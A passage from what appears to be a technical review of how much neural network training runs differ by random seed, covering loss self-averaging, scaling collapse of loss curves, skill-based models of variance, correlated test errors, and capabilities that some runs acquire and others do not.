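| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 4.10 | 0.52 | 0.016 |
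| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.89 | 1.75 | 0.022 |

R is about 8,000 times larger for programming than for HellaSwag. The programming test is short, which adds sampling noise. The models also rarely solved its problems, so even a small spread is large relative to the mean. GSM8K has more questions than ARC-Challenge, but its R is more than thirty times larger because the models solved only 4% of the GSM8K problems.

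Madaan and colleagues also recorded the probability that a model gave to an answer, as well as whether the answer was right. On HellaSwag, the ratio of mean to standard deviation, which equals 1/√R, was 608 for accuracy and 1,921 for probability. They conclude that probabilities are less noisy and better suited to comparing models. Part of this gain arises because the mean includes the score a model would get by guessing. With four options, guessing would score about 0.25 on the probability measure, and the ten runs averaged 0.283. If we subtract the guessing level from both means, the ratio is about 230 for probabilities and 390 for accuracy, so the advantage disappears. On ARC-Challenge, the same subtraction shrinks the advantage from a factor of eight to about one and a half.

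*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports a smaller set of eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, was also relatively stable across these runs, as were HellaSwag scores. Accuracy on many other tests varied greatly, even when the order of the data was fixed.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a language model improves if it is first trained on artificial data. Three runs without this extra stage had average accuracies of 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% over a range of tasks, and adding the stage raised them by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On a separate grammar test, the runs without the stage differed by up to 1.6 points, and the effect of adding it ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. A developer with one run of each kind would have correctly concluded that the stage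 raises average accuracy, but could have concluded that it either helps or hurts grammar.

The evidence from large sets of runs therefore stops at 7 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens. Meta trained its Llama 2 model of that size on about two trillion tokens, and the leading models of 2026 are far larger. The length of training matters because some abilities appear late. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, all ten of Madaan's runs still scored close to chance. The same team trained a single 13-billion-parameter model for longer, and its score improved suddenly at around 800 billion tokens. The ten runs ended too early to show whether they would have improved at the same point in training.

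These sets also cannot establish that R falls as models grow. Ten runs determine a variance only to within about 50%, and Madaan and colleagues trained only one size. *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks* (Elsharkawy, Hooberman and Kahn, 2025) directly measured how the spread in loss changes for tiny networks, but as the training set grows rather than the model. For each size of training set, they trained 150 networks that differed only in their initial weights. The networks recognized handwritten digits, classified photographs or estimated the energy of particles in a simulated detector. As the training set grew, the mean test loss and its standard deviation both fell, but their ratio, which is √R, levelled off.

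Their networks had only 30 units per layer, but Elsharkawy and colleagues calculated that the ratio levels off in infinitely wide networks too. This differs from the rule that variance falls as 1/width because the initial weights are scaled differently. With the scaling in their calculation, even an infinitely wide network starts with random outputs, and training removes this randomness on the training examples but not completely elsewhere. Another common scaling makes the last layer's weights smaller, so the initial output shrinks to zero as width grows. Whether the loss self-averages with width can therefore depend on how the engineer scales the initial weights.

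### Loss curves that coincide after rescaling

A loss curve shows how the loss falls during training. Large models train for longer and reach a lower loss, so their curves look different from those of small models. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found that a simple rescaling makes the curves coincide. They trained transformers, the usual architecture for language models, with about 10 million to 80 million parameters. The models learned to predict either chess moves or the contents of small images. Each size received the compute-optimal amount of training, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed budget of computation. The rescaled loss is

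ℓ(x) = (L(x t*) − L₀) / (L(t*) − L₀),

where L is the loss, t* is the full amount of training for that size, and x is the fraction completed. L₀ is the irreducible loss, the estimated level that no amount of training or size could beat. Every rescaled curve equals 1 at the end of training by construction. But the curves of all sizes also nearly coincided before the end. Physicists call this a scaling collapse when it happens to measurements from systems of different sizes.

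The collapse follows from a common form of scaling law. Suppose that, in suitable units, a model with p parameters has loss

L = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

after an amount t of training, where μ and ν are positive constants. The cost of training is proportional to p times t. The lowest loss for a fixed cost occurs where μ t^(−μ) = ν p^(−ν), so at the end of compute-optimal training the two terms have the same ratio, r = ν/μ, at every size. Substituting this into the rescaled loss gives

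ℓ(x) = (r x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1).

This expression no longer depends on the number of parameters. For example, if r = 1 and μ = 0.5, then a quarter of the way through training, the reducible loss, L − L₀, of a model of any size is 1.5 times its final value.

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and the curves then no longer follow this formula. Qiu and colleagues found that the curves still collapse. The noise in the training steps, relative to the reducible loss, depended on the fraction of training completed but hardly on model size, so a given learning-rate schedule bends the curves of all sizes in the same way.

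Qiu and colleagues compared σ, the relative standard deviation of the reducible loss across seeds at a single model size, with Δ, the relative standard deviation of the rescaled curves across all sizes and seeds. With a constant learning rate, Δ was about as large as σ for most of training. With a learning rate that fell to zero, Δ was smaller than σ, which they call supercollapse, in some cases for the entire second half of training.

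Δ can be smaller than σ because σ measures the spread of the original curves, while Δ measures the spread after dividing each curve by its own final value. A run whose reducible loss is 2% above average near the end of training will probably finish about 2% above average, and the division cancels most of this deviation. If ψ(x) is a run's relative deviation from the average curve, the rescaled curve deviates by about ψ(x) − ψ(1). When both terms have variance σ² and correlation ρ, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is less than σ² if ρ is above one half. A falling learning rate raises ρ, because the last steps add little new noise.

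Supercollapse therefore shows that the path to the final loss has the same shape in different runs and at different sizes. It does not show that two seeds reach the same final loss, because dividing each run's loss by its own final value removes any such difference before the comparison. Dividing by the average final loss of each size instead would make Δ about as large as σ again.

Several changes break the collapse:

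- **The wrong irreducible loss.** Subtracting a value far from L₀ separates the curves.
- **The wrong learning rate.** Qiu and colleagues normally adjusted the initial weights and learning rates to the width of the network by a set of rules called μP. When they used one learning rate for all widths instead, the curves of some simpler networks separated, even at small sizes where the final losses were almost identical.
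- **The wrong amount of data.** For the chess models, the best amount of training grew as the number of parameters to the power 1.02. An exponent of 1.2 made the final losses only slightly worse but clearly disrupted the collapse.

*Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to language models with up to 3.9 billion parameters. The curves coincided if three settings matched across sizes: the number of training tokens per parameter, the learning-rate schedule, and the share of training over which the optimizer effectively averages its past updates. Meta's Llama 2 models differ in the first and third settings, and their curves do not coincide. The paper mainly compared models of different sizes, so it provides more evidence about agreement between sizes than between seeds.

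They also used the collapse to find a fault in one run of a 1.8-billion-parameter model. The loss visibly rose only after 90% of training, but comparing it with a smaller model's rescaled curve showed that the problem had begun at about 60%, when the run restarted on a different allocation of computers. The cause was a numerical error that occurred only when the computers processed examples in groups of certain sizes. After they corrected it and restarted from an earlier point, the run followed the expected curve closely.

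In August 2026 the collapse also appeared in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. In *ABRA*, Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained text-to-image models with 60, 120 and 250 million parameters, using four seeds per size to vary both the initial weights and the order of the data. After the first 15% of training, Δ stayed at or below σ, although the learning rate was constant. This is a weaker test than the transformer test, because it covers only a fourfold range of sizes and the training loss of diffusion models is very noisy. In the 250-million-parameter model, the random variation from batch to batch was four to seven times larger than the improvement over 10,000 steps. Such noise raises σ, which makes small differences between sizes hard to detect. Chickering and colleagues had to smooth both measures with a moving average.

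### Learning mechanics

Regularities of this kind have encouraged some researchers to expect a general theory. In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, proposed to call it learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics that describe motion. It would predict summary statistics of training and leave the individual weights aside, much as the theory of gases predicts pressure without following each molecule. Among the quantities that already obey simple laws, at least approximately, they name:

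- the test loss, which falls as a power of computation, data and model size;
- the sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss surface in its most strongly curved direction;
- the arrangement of classes in the last hidden layer of a classifier, where examples of one class gather around a common point and these points end up at equal distances from one another;
- the first-layer weights, which align with the directions in which a change of input most affects the output.

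Repeated runs agree on sharpness because feedback during training holds it near the same value, whereas Brout's argument relies on averaging over many independent blocks. Suppose the loss near a minimum has curvature h in some direction. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, the weights swing back and forth across the minimum, moving farther from it with each step. In a real network, these swings move the weights towards regions of lower curvature. When each step uses the whole training set, sharpness therefore tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η and then stay there. With a learning rate of 0.01, this value is 200 whatever the seed.

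Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions for the average case to guarantees for the worst case. Guarantees that cover every possible network and data set tend to be too loose to explain why real networks perform so well. Focusing on averages has little downside for self-averaging quantities, but the average of a run-specific property may not describe any actual run. The group also hopes to provide rigorous foundations for AI safety, though researchers dispute how much studying averages can help with that.

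Simon and colleagues reject the common objection that neural networks are black boxes too complicated for any theory, because the equations that change the weights are known exactly and researchers can record every weight and repeat any experiment. They accept that following hundreds of billions of parameters individually is nearly hopeless, but point out that physics overcame the same difficulty with molecules by studying the limit of infinite size. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, similarly compare networks that have far more parameters than necessary with a physical system so large that its fluctuations vanish. Simon and colleagues also reject the claim that theory is unimportant because engineers succeed without it. They argue that theory already helps engineers choose model sizes and learning rates, and that governments will find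 it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe.

The theory's proponents do not think it should describe everything, and they expect it to fail for many small or specially constructed networks. Most summary statistics do not seem to follow any simple law. No existing theory can reliably predict from the data and architecture how fast even the test loss will fall as models grow.

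Much of the programme also rests on an unproven assumption, which Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. It holds that practical networks are noisy approximations to infinitely large ones, and that finite size generally makes them worse while saving data and computation. The hypothesis would be false if finite size had a benefit that no other method could provide. Even if it is true, runs may still differ in some ways, because an infinite limit can be random, as in the two-cluster task of Ben Arous and colleagues.

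## How a predictable total is made of unpredictable parts

Two small language models that differ only in their seed can have nearly the same loss but choose different answers to more than a third of four-option questions (a kappa near 0.5). This is possible because the loss is an average over very many things that a network may or may not have learned. A simple model shows how much networks can vary in what they learn while their losses stay close, and when that variation makes their losses differ.

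### Ten thousand skills of equal weight

Suppose there are N = 10,000 equally important skills, and a run learns each one with probability p = 0.5, independently of the others. The share of skills that a run learns has a mean of 0.50, a variance of 0.25/10,000 and a standard deviation of 0.005. About 95% of runs learn between 49% and 51% of the skills. The shares for two runs will usually be within one percentage point of each other, although the runs differ on about 5,000 skills. The relative variance R is 0.0001 for the share and 1 for any single skill.

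Now let every pair of skills have correlation ρ, so that a run with one skill is slightly more likely to have another. The variance of the share becomes

Var(share) = p(1 − p) [1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ].

With ρ = 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.05, ten times larger than before, even though the correlation is small. A run that has one skill has any given other skill with probability 50.5% instead of 50%. The share varies as much as it would with 99 independent skills. Adding more skills hardly reduces this variation, because R approaches ρ(1 − p)/p, here 0.01, as N grows. The share is therefore not self-averaging, for the same reason that Brout's argument fails for a magnet whose blocks are correlated.

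Anything that affects many skills at once, such as a loss spike, will correlate them. Weak correlations between skills can become strong correlations between tests. If any two skills have correlation ρ, and two tests each depend on m skills with none in common, the test scores have correlation mρ/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.01, this is 0.50 for tests of 100 skills and 0.91 for tests of 1,000. Some PolyPythias runs did better than others on several tests at once, and a weak influence on very many skills would be enough to explain this.

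Negative correlation makes the total vary less. If a network had room for exactly 5,000 skills and every run filled it, ρ would be −1/9,999 and the total would not vary. Two runs would still disagree on about half of the skills.

### Skills of unequal weight

Some skills are useful in almost every sentence and others almost never. Let skill i have a weight proportional to i^−(1+a), where a is a positive constant, and let the remaining loss be the total weight of the skills that a run has not learned. Suppose also that training reaches the same frontier n in every run. All runs learn the skills far below n and none learns those far above it, so only the skills near n are uncertain. Their number is proportional to n, and runs learn them independently of one another.

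Each uncertain skill adds a variance proportional to its squared weight, which is of order n^−(2+2a). There are about n such skills, so the variance of the loss is of order

n × n^−(2+2a) = n^−(1+2a).

The mean remaining loss is roughly the sum of i^−(1+a) over all i above n, which is of order n^−a. Dividing the variance by the square of the mean gives

R ~ n^−(1+2a) / n^−2a = 1/n.

For example, let a = 1, and suppose each run learns every skill up to n, each skill between n and 2n with probability one half, and no skill beyond 2n. The mean remaining loss is then about 0.75/n, and R is about 0.13/n. With n = 10,000, two runs differ on about 5,000 skills, but the standard deviation of the remaining loss is only 0.36% of its mean.

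This is only an illustration, since nobody has a list of a network's skills. It also depends heavily on the assumption that all runs share the same frontier. If the frontier varies between runs by a fraction δ, the remaining loss varies by about aδ, which adds a²δ² to R however large n is. In the case above, a 1% spread in the frontier would add more to R than all the independent skills together.

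The discrete skills and their weights come from a theory of scaling laws. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that what a network learns is made up of indivisible pieces, called quanta. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and how often each is useful follows a power law. After a network has learned the first n quanta, its remaining loss is proportional to n^−a. If each quantum takes up a fixed number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the network, so R in the illustration would fall as 1/size.

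Unlike the illustration, the original theory assumes that a well-trained network learns the quanta strictly in order of usefulness, so two runs with the same number of quanta have the same ones. Michaud and colleagues' own experiments suggest that the order is looser. They trained networks on 500 artificial subtasks, each of which asks whether three particular bits out of 100 contain an odd number of ones. Subtask i appeared with a frequency proportional to i^−1.4. The total loss fell smoothly as a power law, although the networks learned individual subtasks abruptly and only roughly in order of frequency. The results were noisier when the researchers varied the size of the network than when they varied the amount of data, where all runs had the same seed. They suspect that the initial weights influence which subtasks a network learns.

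The evidence from language models is weaker. On most words, the loss fell at several model sizes instead of at just one. To explain this, Michaud and colleagues suppose that most predictions draw on several quanta. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete. They also point out that some quanta may depend on others, which would make them correlated. If a hundred quanta all require the same earlier one, a run that doesn't learn it won't learn any of the hundred.

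An older calculation gives the same value of R when the randomness comes from the data instead of the seed. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) considered a learner that memorizes the correct label of every feature it meets and errs on every feature it has not met. Feature i appears with probability proportional to i^−(1+a). After D examples, the learner has typically met the features up to a rank n of order D^(1/(1+a)). Hutter found that the error, averaged over training, has a mean of order D^(−a/(1+a)) and a variance of order D^(−(1+2a)/(1+a)). In terms of n, these are n^(−a) and n^(−(1+2a)), so R is again of order 1/n.

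Hutter calls this model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning, but it shows that self-averaging depends on what is measured. The error on the next example is either 0 or 1. If its mean is μ, its relative variance is (1 − μ)/μ, which grows as the learner improves. Only the average over many examples self-averages. Michaud and colleagues add that the variance is lower if a network needs many examples of a skill to learn it. The number of examples that happen to appear varies by about 100% if the expected number is one, but by only 10% if it is a hundred, so there are fewer skills whose learning depends on chance.

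### Independent errors in image classifiers

Researchers cannot observe skills directly, but they can observe which test items a network gets wrong. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) traced most of the accuracy differences between CIFAR-10 runs to the finite test set. That result assumes that errors are independent, meaning that an error on one image makes an error on any other neither more nor less likely. Jordan trained 60,000 networks for each of several training lengths, which was enough to check this assumption.

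After 64 epochs, or passes through the training data, 36.2% of the networks classified one test image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would be expected to get both right, and 21.83% did. Of all the pairs of images in the test set, only five deviated from independence by more than two percentage points.

For these long runs, the formula for independent errors predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points in test accuracy, and the observed value was 0.149. After only four epochs it failed badly, with a prediction of 0.22 against an observed 0.56. The excess over the formula measures real differences in quality. Jordan proved that, for n test images,

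n/(n − 1) × (observed variance − variance predicted by independence)

is an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of images of the same kind. The standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.52 points after four epochs and 0.033 after 64.

A lemma in the paper connects this result to the skill model by showing that the variance of the true error rate equals the covariance between errors on two images, averaged over all pairs of images. Dividing that covariance by the average variance for a single image gives a typical correlation of about 0.0006 after four epochs and 0.000005 after 64. Even the small correlation at four epochs was enough to make the spread in test accuracy two and a half times as large as independent errors would produce.

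Jordan also divided the test images into two halves. After long training, the runs that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. The best run on the first half was below average on the second.

Why do runs differ on individual images at all, if they are equally good? Jordan's explanation relies on an earlier finding about calibration. If 30% of runs classify each of a group of images as cats, about 30% of those images really are cats. Consider a task with two classes and an image that a fraction q of runs assign to the first class. If the image belongs to that class with probability q, a run errs on it with probability 2q(1 − q), while the variance of its answer is q(1 − q), exactly half as much. The variance in test accuracy is therefore about

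(error rate) / 2n,

as long as true accuracy hardly varies. Jordan tested this formula on 511 two-class tasks made by regrouping the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and it accounted for 99.6% of the differences in the standard deviation of test error. With an error rate of 5% and 10,000 images, it gives a standard deviation of 0.16 points. Calibrated networks with a nonzero error rate cannot avoid this variation.

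### Where errors occur together

Independence was found in particular training set-ups, and Jordan also found exceptions. One came from fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower task. Jordan fine-tuned two versions of BERT a thousand times each to recognize paraphrases. True accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller version but 2.08 for the larger, whose training was unstable. For the larger version, trying several seeds and keeping the best one does help.

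The other exception is test data that differ from the training data. Runs that are interchangeable on familiar inputs may still differ in accuracy on such data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on similar photographs but 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object, and nobody knew why.

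Later studies found both patterns. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, analyzed 1,000 small CIFAR-10 networks. Their accuracies averaged 48.7% with a standard deviation of 1.36 points, and sampling noise could explain only about a seventh of the variance. A minority of seeds did much worse than the rest, with the worst 8 points below the median. Knopov and Shvai also examined 25 of the MultiBERTs models after fine-tuning. The standard deviation was 0.2 points on one large language test but 6.1 on a test of 277 questions about whether one sentence implies another, far more than chance would produce on a test that short. A researcher would need about 636 runs of each method on that test to have an 80% chance of establishing that two equally good methods differ by less than one point, compared with five runs on a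 test of sentiment.

The usual formula for sampling noise, p(1 − p)/n with a single average accuracy p, can mislead in such comparisons. On the sentiment test, the observed variance was less than a third of what this formula gives. All 25 models answered the same 82% of the items correctly, so only the remaining items could contribute to the variance. A variance below the formula's value therefore doesn't prove that errors are independent. It is fairer to compare the observed variance with the formula for independent errors, which uses each item's own error rate.

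Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of language models that differed only in their training seed. If the seed made no real difference, about 5% of pairs should differ significantly at the 5% level. More than 5% did on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, but fewer did on HellaSwag. Too few significant differences would fit a negative correlation, in which a run that gains on some questions loses on others, though one test cannot establish this. Wang also notes that a training seed affects all questions at once, so it can correlate a model's answers, unlike the random choice of words in each answer.

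Errors can also be correlated within one type of question. *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* (2026) reports three training runs of a model that answers questions about musical performances on video. Their final validation losses ranged from 0.198 to 0.207, but their accuracies were 91.6%, 97.3% and 99.1%, and the least accurate run had the lowest training loss. Most of the difference in accuracy came from comparison questions, on which one run scored about 76% and another 100%.

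Robustness is a more extreme example. A network's certified robustness is the share of inputs for which a program can prove that no change to the pixels below a certain size will alter the network's answer. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured it on 100 images for each of ten networks that recognize handwritten digits. At one size of change, the average was 54.3% and the standard deviation between seeds was 28.9 points. Using a sample of only 100 images could account for at most 5 of those points. When Le and Cao repeated Jordan's test with two halves of the images, the correlation between the halves was 0.99. Averaging over images did not cancel the differences between networks, because a network that was unusually fragile on some images was fragile on the others too.

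The accuracies of the same ten networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, partly because Le and Cao stopped each run once it reached 99.4% accuracy. The program had only five minutes to find each proof, so some networks may be robust in ways it could not prove. On a second task, detecting frost in images of Mars, the standard deviation was mostly 5 or 6 points, not much more than sampling noise, and the correlation between halves ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. Le and Cao conclude that a lucky seed may not stay lucky on new data. Alternatively, the Mars networks may have differed less from each other, so that noise hid most of their differences.

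### The words on which language models diverge

Right and wrong answers are a coarse measure of a language model. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the runs' predicted probabilities directly. They used five of the ten PolyPythias runs at each model size and a sample of 4,662 tokens of text. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

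KL = Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w)),

where p and q are the probabilities that two models assign to each possible next token w. It is 0 if the models agree completely and grows as their predictions separate.

The runs went through four phases:

- **Up to about step 16**, all models gave every token nearly the same probability, so they differed little.
- **From step 16 to 256**, they quickly became more alike. They were learning how common each token is, and they mostly ignored the preceding text.
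- **From step 256 to 2,000**, they quickly became less alike, as they began to use the preceding text.
- **After step 2,000**, they slowly became more alike again. Larger models did so faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun.

The loss fell throughout, even while the models moved apart. This is possible because the loss depends on how far each model is from the true probabilities of the text, not on the distance between models. If two hikers start together ten kilometers south of a town, and one ends up five kilometers east of it and the other five kilometers west, both have halved their distance to the town. But they are now ten kilometers apart.

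The models' final agreement depended strongly on the kind of word. They converged on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but diverged on rare tokens and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, the trained models differed more from one another than the untrained ones had. Fehlauer and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects of frequency and word type, and found evidence for both.

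This agrees with part of the weighted skill model, in which all runs learn the skills that are useful most often and differ in the skills that are useful less often. But the model treats all runs that haven't learned a skill as identical. In real networks, each run seems to make its own errors on a rare word, so runs can disagree far beyond the frontier.

The trend with size is encouraging, but the evidence comes from five small model sizes and English text. One of the five runs at 410 million parameters, seed 3, had failed, so normal runs of that size may agree more closely than the averages indicate. The learning rate was still rising during the earliest phases, which may have affected their timing. But Fehlauer and colleagues found broadly similar phases on a test of grammar. The MultiBERTs models also diverged and then slowly reconverged, though their saved checkpoints begin too late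 to show the first two phases.

### Similar losses and the best possible network

The forum post *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory* attributes the nearly equal losses of different training runs to the law of large numbers, the theorem that the average of many independent quantities settles near its expected value. On this account, many structures could form in a network, each with a certain probability, and the loss is roughly the sum of the effects of those that do, so nearly equal losses don't show that training has found the best weights the architecture allows.

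The model of 10,000 equal skills shows why running more seeds would not reveal the difference. The best possible network has all 10,000 skills, but a typical run has about 5,000, and even the best of a million runs would have about 5,240. An engineer who saw a million results between 47% and 53% might mistake 53% for a natural limit, although every one of those networks lacks about half of the skills it could have learned.

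The post's example from real networks comes from research on lottery tickets, small subnetworks that happen to start with favorable weights. If researchers train a network, remove everything except such a subnetwork, and train it again from new random weights, its final loss is much worse than it can reach from its original starting weights. Training from a random start therefore does not find some good weights that exist. According to the post, developers also stop training large language models while the loss is still falling, so the final weights are not even a local minimum, a point from which every small change makes the loss worse.

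The author makes an exception for the training loss of networks with far more parameters than they need, which can come close to its minimum in every run. The author is about 95% confident in the main claims but expects the concept of separate structures to need revision. In a reply published with the post, Simon-Pepin Lehalleur takes the argument to imply that runs differ greatly in their weights but very little in the function they compute. The results on rare words and sketches suggest that the functions differ too, at least on some inputs.

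Runs can reach similar losses for reasons other than the law of large numbers. They would also agree if they all learned the same skills in the same order, as in the strict version of the quantization model, or if some feedback held the loss near a fixed value, as it does with sharpness. Researchers have to look at the parts to tell these explanations apart. Jordan's long runs support averaging most directly, because individual errors varied from run to run and were almost independent. No one has published a comparable test with thousands of runs of a language model.

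## Capabilities that some runs acquire and others do not

Jordan's image classifiers disagreed on individual photographs, each of which counted for a ten-thousandth of the test score. Two training runs of a language model can also differ in a whole skill, such as adding long numbers, and that skill may determine the entire score on a test. Researchers first noticed such skills when they compared models of different sizes, and they debated what caused the sudden jumps in score before they looked at how much runs of the same size vary.

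### Two explanations of sudden jumps

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it. On two- and three-digit arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, where the score rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. On this view, a model gains a skill once it is large enough. A problem that takes many steps in sequence, for example, may require a minimum number of layers. Wei and colleagues thought better training data might lower the required size.

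In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed the jumps to the scoring. Suppose that a model with N parameters gets each token of an answer right with probability

p = exp(−(N/c)^α),

where c is a positive constant and α a negative one, so that p rises smoothly with size. If only a perfect answer counts and the answer has L tokens, the score is about p^L. Let p be 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four increasing sizes. For five-token answers, the scores are 0.03%, 1%, 8% and 33%, which looks like total failure followed by sudden success. The average number of wrong tokens falls evenly, from 4 to 3 to 2 to 1.

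Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on GPT-3's arithmetic. The jumps vanished when they counted the corrections each answer needed. When they used more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple choice. They state that they do not rule out real emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford HAI, saying that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric.

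Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved at model sizes where accuracy was still flat, but they could not use this to predict the size at which accuracy would rise. Both groups compared models of different sizes without repeating runs at each size, so neither could tell how much of a jump was due to chance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the dispute as being about whether the jumps are thresholds of scale or artifacts of measurement.

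### Hundreds of runs at each size

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on two tasks, with 200 seeds at each size for addition and 250 for counting. The addition models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. They wrote the answer from the last digit to the first, with markers for each digit's position, to make the task learnable. The counting models were trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and had to continue to 60 in the test. An answer counted only if it was entirely correct.

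At many sizes, the addition models' results were bimodal, with one cluster of runs that extended the rule to longer numbers and another that mostly failed. As the models gained layers or attention heads, the most common accuracy jumped from low to high at one size, while the mean and the share of runs scoring above 20% rose more gradually.

These facts fit together if a run at a given size succeeds with probability q. If successful runs have average accuracy a and failed runs have average accuracy b, then

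mean accuracy = qa + (1 − q)b.

Suppose runs that acquire a capability have an accuracy a of 90%, the other runs have an accuracy b of 5%, and the fraction q of runs that acquire it rises over four model sizes from 30% to 45%, 55% and 70%. The mean accuracy then rises from 31% to 43%, 52% and 65%. If the two clusters of accuracies are equally narrow, the most common accuracy is 5% at the first two sizes and 90% at the last two. The most common accuracy jumps when q passes one half, although nothing special happens to the models at that point.

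Most published curves have one run per size, so each point comes from either the cluster of runs that succeed or the cluster that fail. Suppose the probability q that a run succeeds is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing sizes, and a developer trains one model of each size. The developer has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success, and a 41% chance of seeing a larger model fail after a smaller one has succeeded. Two developers who both see a clean jump may well see it at different sizes.

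In counting runs by Zhao and colleagues, the curve across network sizes jumped sharply for seed 93 and rose almost in a straight line for seed 205. Using the same seed at different sizes does not meaningfully link the runs, because the networks have different numbers of weights to fill. Each curve is therefore a series of unrelated draws, and another set of seeds would give another curve.

Some changes with size were abrupt even across hundreds of runs. Single-layer models trained to count were almost perfect at the training lengths, but all of them failed on longer sequences, regardless of width. On the addition task, successful runs appeared suddenly once a model had at least three layers or at least two heads per layer, which Zhao and colleagues regard as the minimum capacity for the task. The most common result jumped at a larger size, so someone who trained one model of each size would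 probably overestimate the capacity that addition requires.

Separating the share of successful runs from their quality also explained a strange result in counting. As the researchers widened four-layer models, mean accuracy fell and then rose. The mean accuracy of successful runs, here those above 50%, rose throughout, so the initial fall came from a dip in the probability of success. A forecast for a larger model would therefore need to estimate both the chance that a run succeeds and how well a successful run performs.

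Schaeffer and colleagues distrust scores like exact match, so Zhao and colleagues also computed the loss on the worst token of each answer, averaged over all problems. The addition runs still formed clusters on this score, which has no threshold. But a steep enough continuous score can also create clusters. For example, if the log-odds of a correct answer follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation above about 1.4, the probability of a correct answer has two peaks. The worst-token loss is also an extreme measure, since it ignores the rest of a long answer. The clusters are more convincing on an ordinary loss, which the researchers measured in their next experiment.

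### Eighty restarts of a language model

Zhao and colleagues reset part of a large language model for each run instead of training a whole one 80 times. They used Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. In each run, they gave the last attention layer and the output layer new random weights, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news articles and practice questions for MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge.

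They trained 80 such runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model for each mixture:

- With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near 0%. Guessing would give 25%, so these models were not choosing a valid option at all.
- With 10%, one cluster of runs stayed near 0% while another scored 25% or more.
- With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or better.

The clusters differed mainly in whether the models had learned the answer format. Models that had learned to name one of the four options scored at least as well as guessing, and some also recovered part of the original model's knowledge. More training data had the same effect on the distribution as larger model size had in the addition task.

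The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or better in every run with 10% MMLU questions, a mixture on which the smaller model's results had varied between runs. Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model's size. However, they trained it for five passes through the data and the smaller model for two, so part of the improvement may have come from the longer training.

They applied Hartigan's dip test to the loss on MMLU questions to check that the clusters were real. The test uses the cumulative curve of a sample, which gives the fraction of runs at or below each value. If a distribution has one peak, its cumulative curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the sample's curve and the closest curve of that shape. It is near 0 for a large sample with one peak and approaches its maximum of 1/4 when half the runs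 have one value and half another. Statisticians usually compare it with the dips of random samples from a flat distribution.

For the smaller model with 10% MMLU questions, the dip test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001), though it does not show how many clusters there are. Some clusters appeared only in the loss. With 5% MMLU questions, for instance, nearly all runs had an accuracy near zero, but their losses fell into separate groups. If the all-or-nothing score had created the clusters, one would expect them to appear in accuracy but not in loss.

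The distribution of the ordinary language-modeling loss across 80 seeds had one smooth, nearly symmetric peak. An engineer watching only that loss would have had no reason to suspect that only some of the models could answer a multiple-choice question.

All these runs began with the same pretrained model and kept most of its weights. The experiment therefore measures how much chance affects relearning a lost skill. Complete pretraining runs could vary more or less than these did.

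### When larger models divide more sharply

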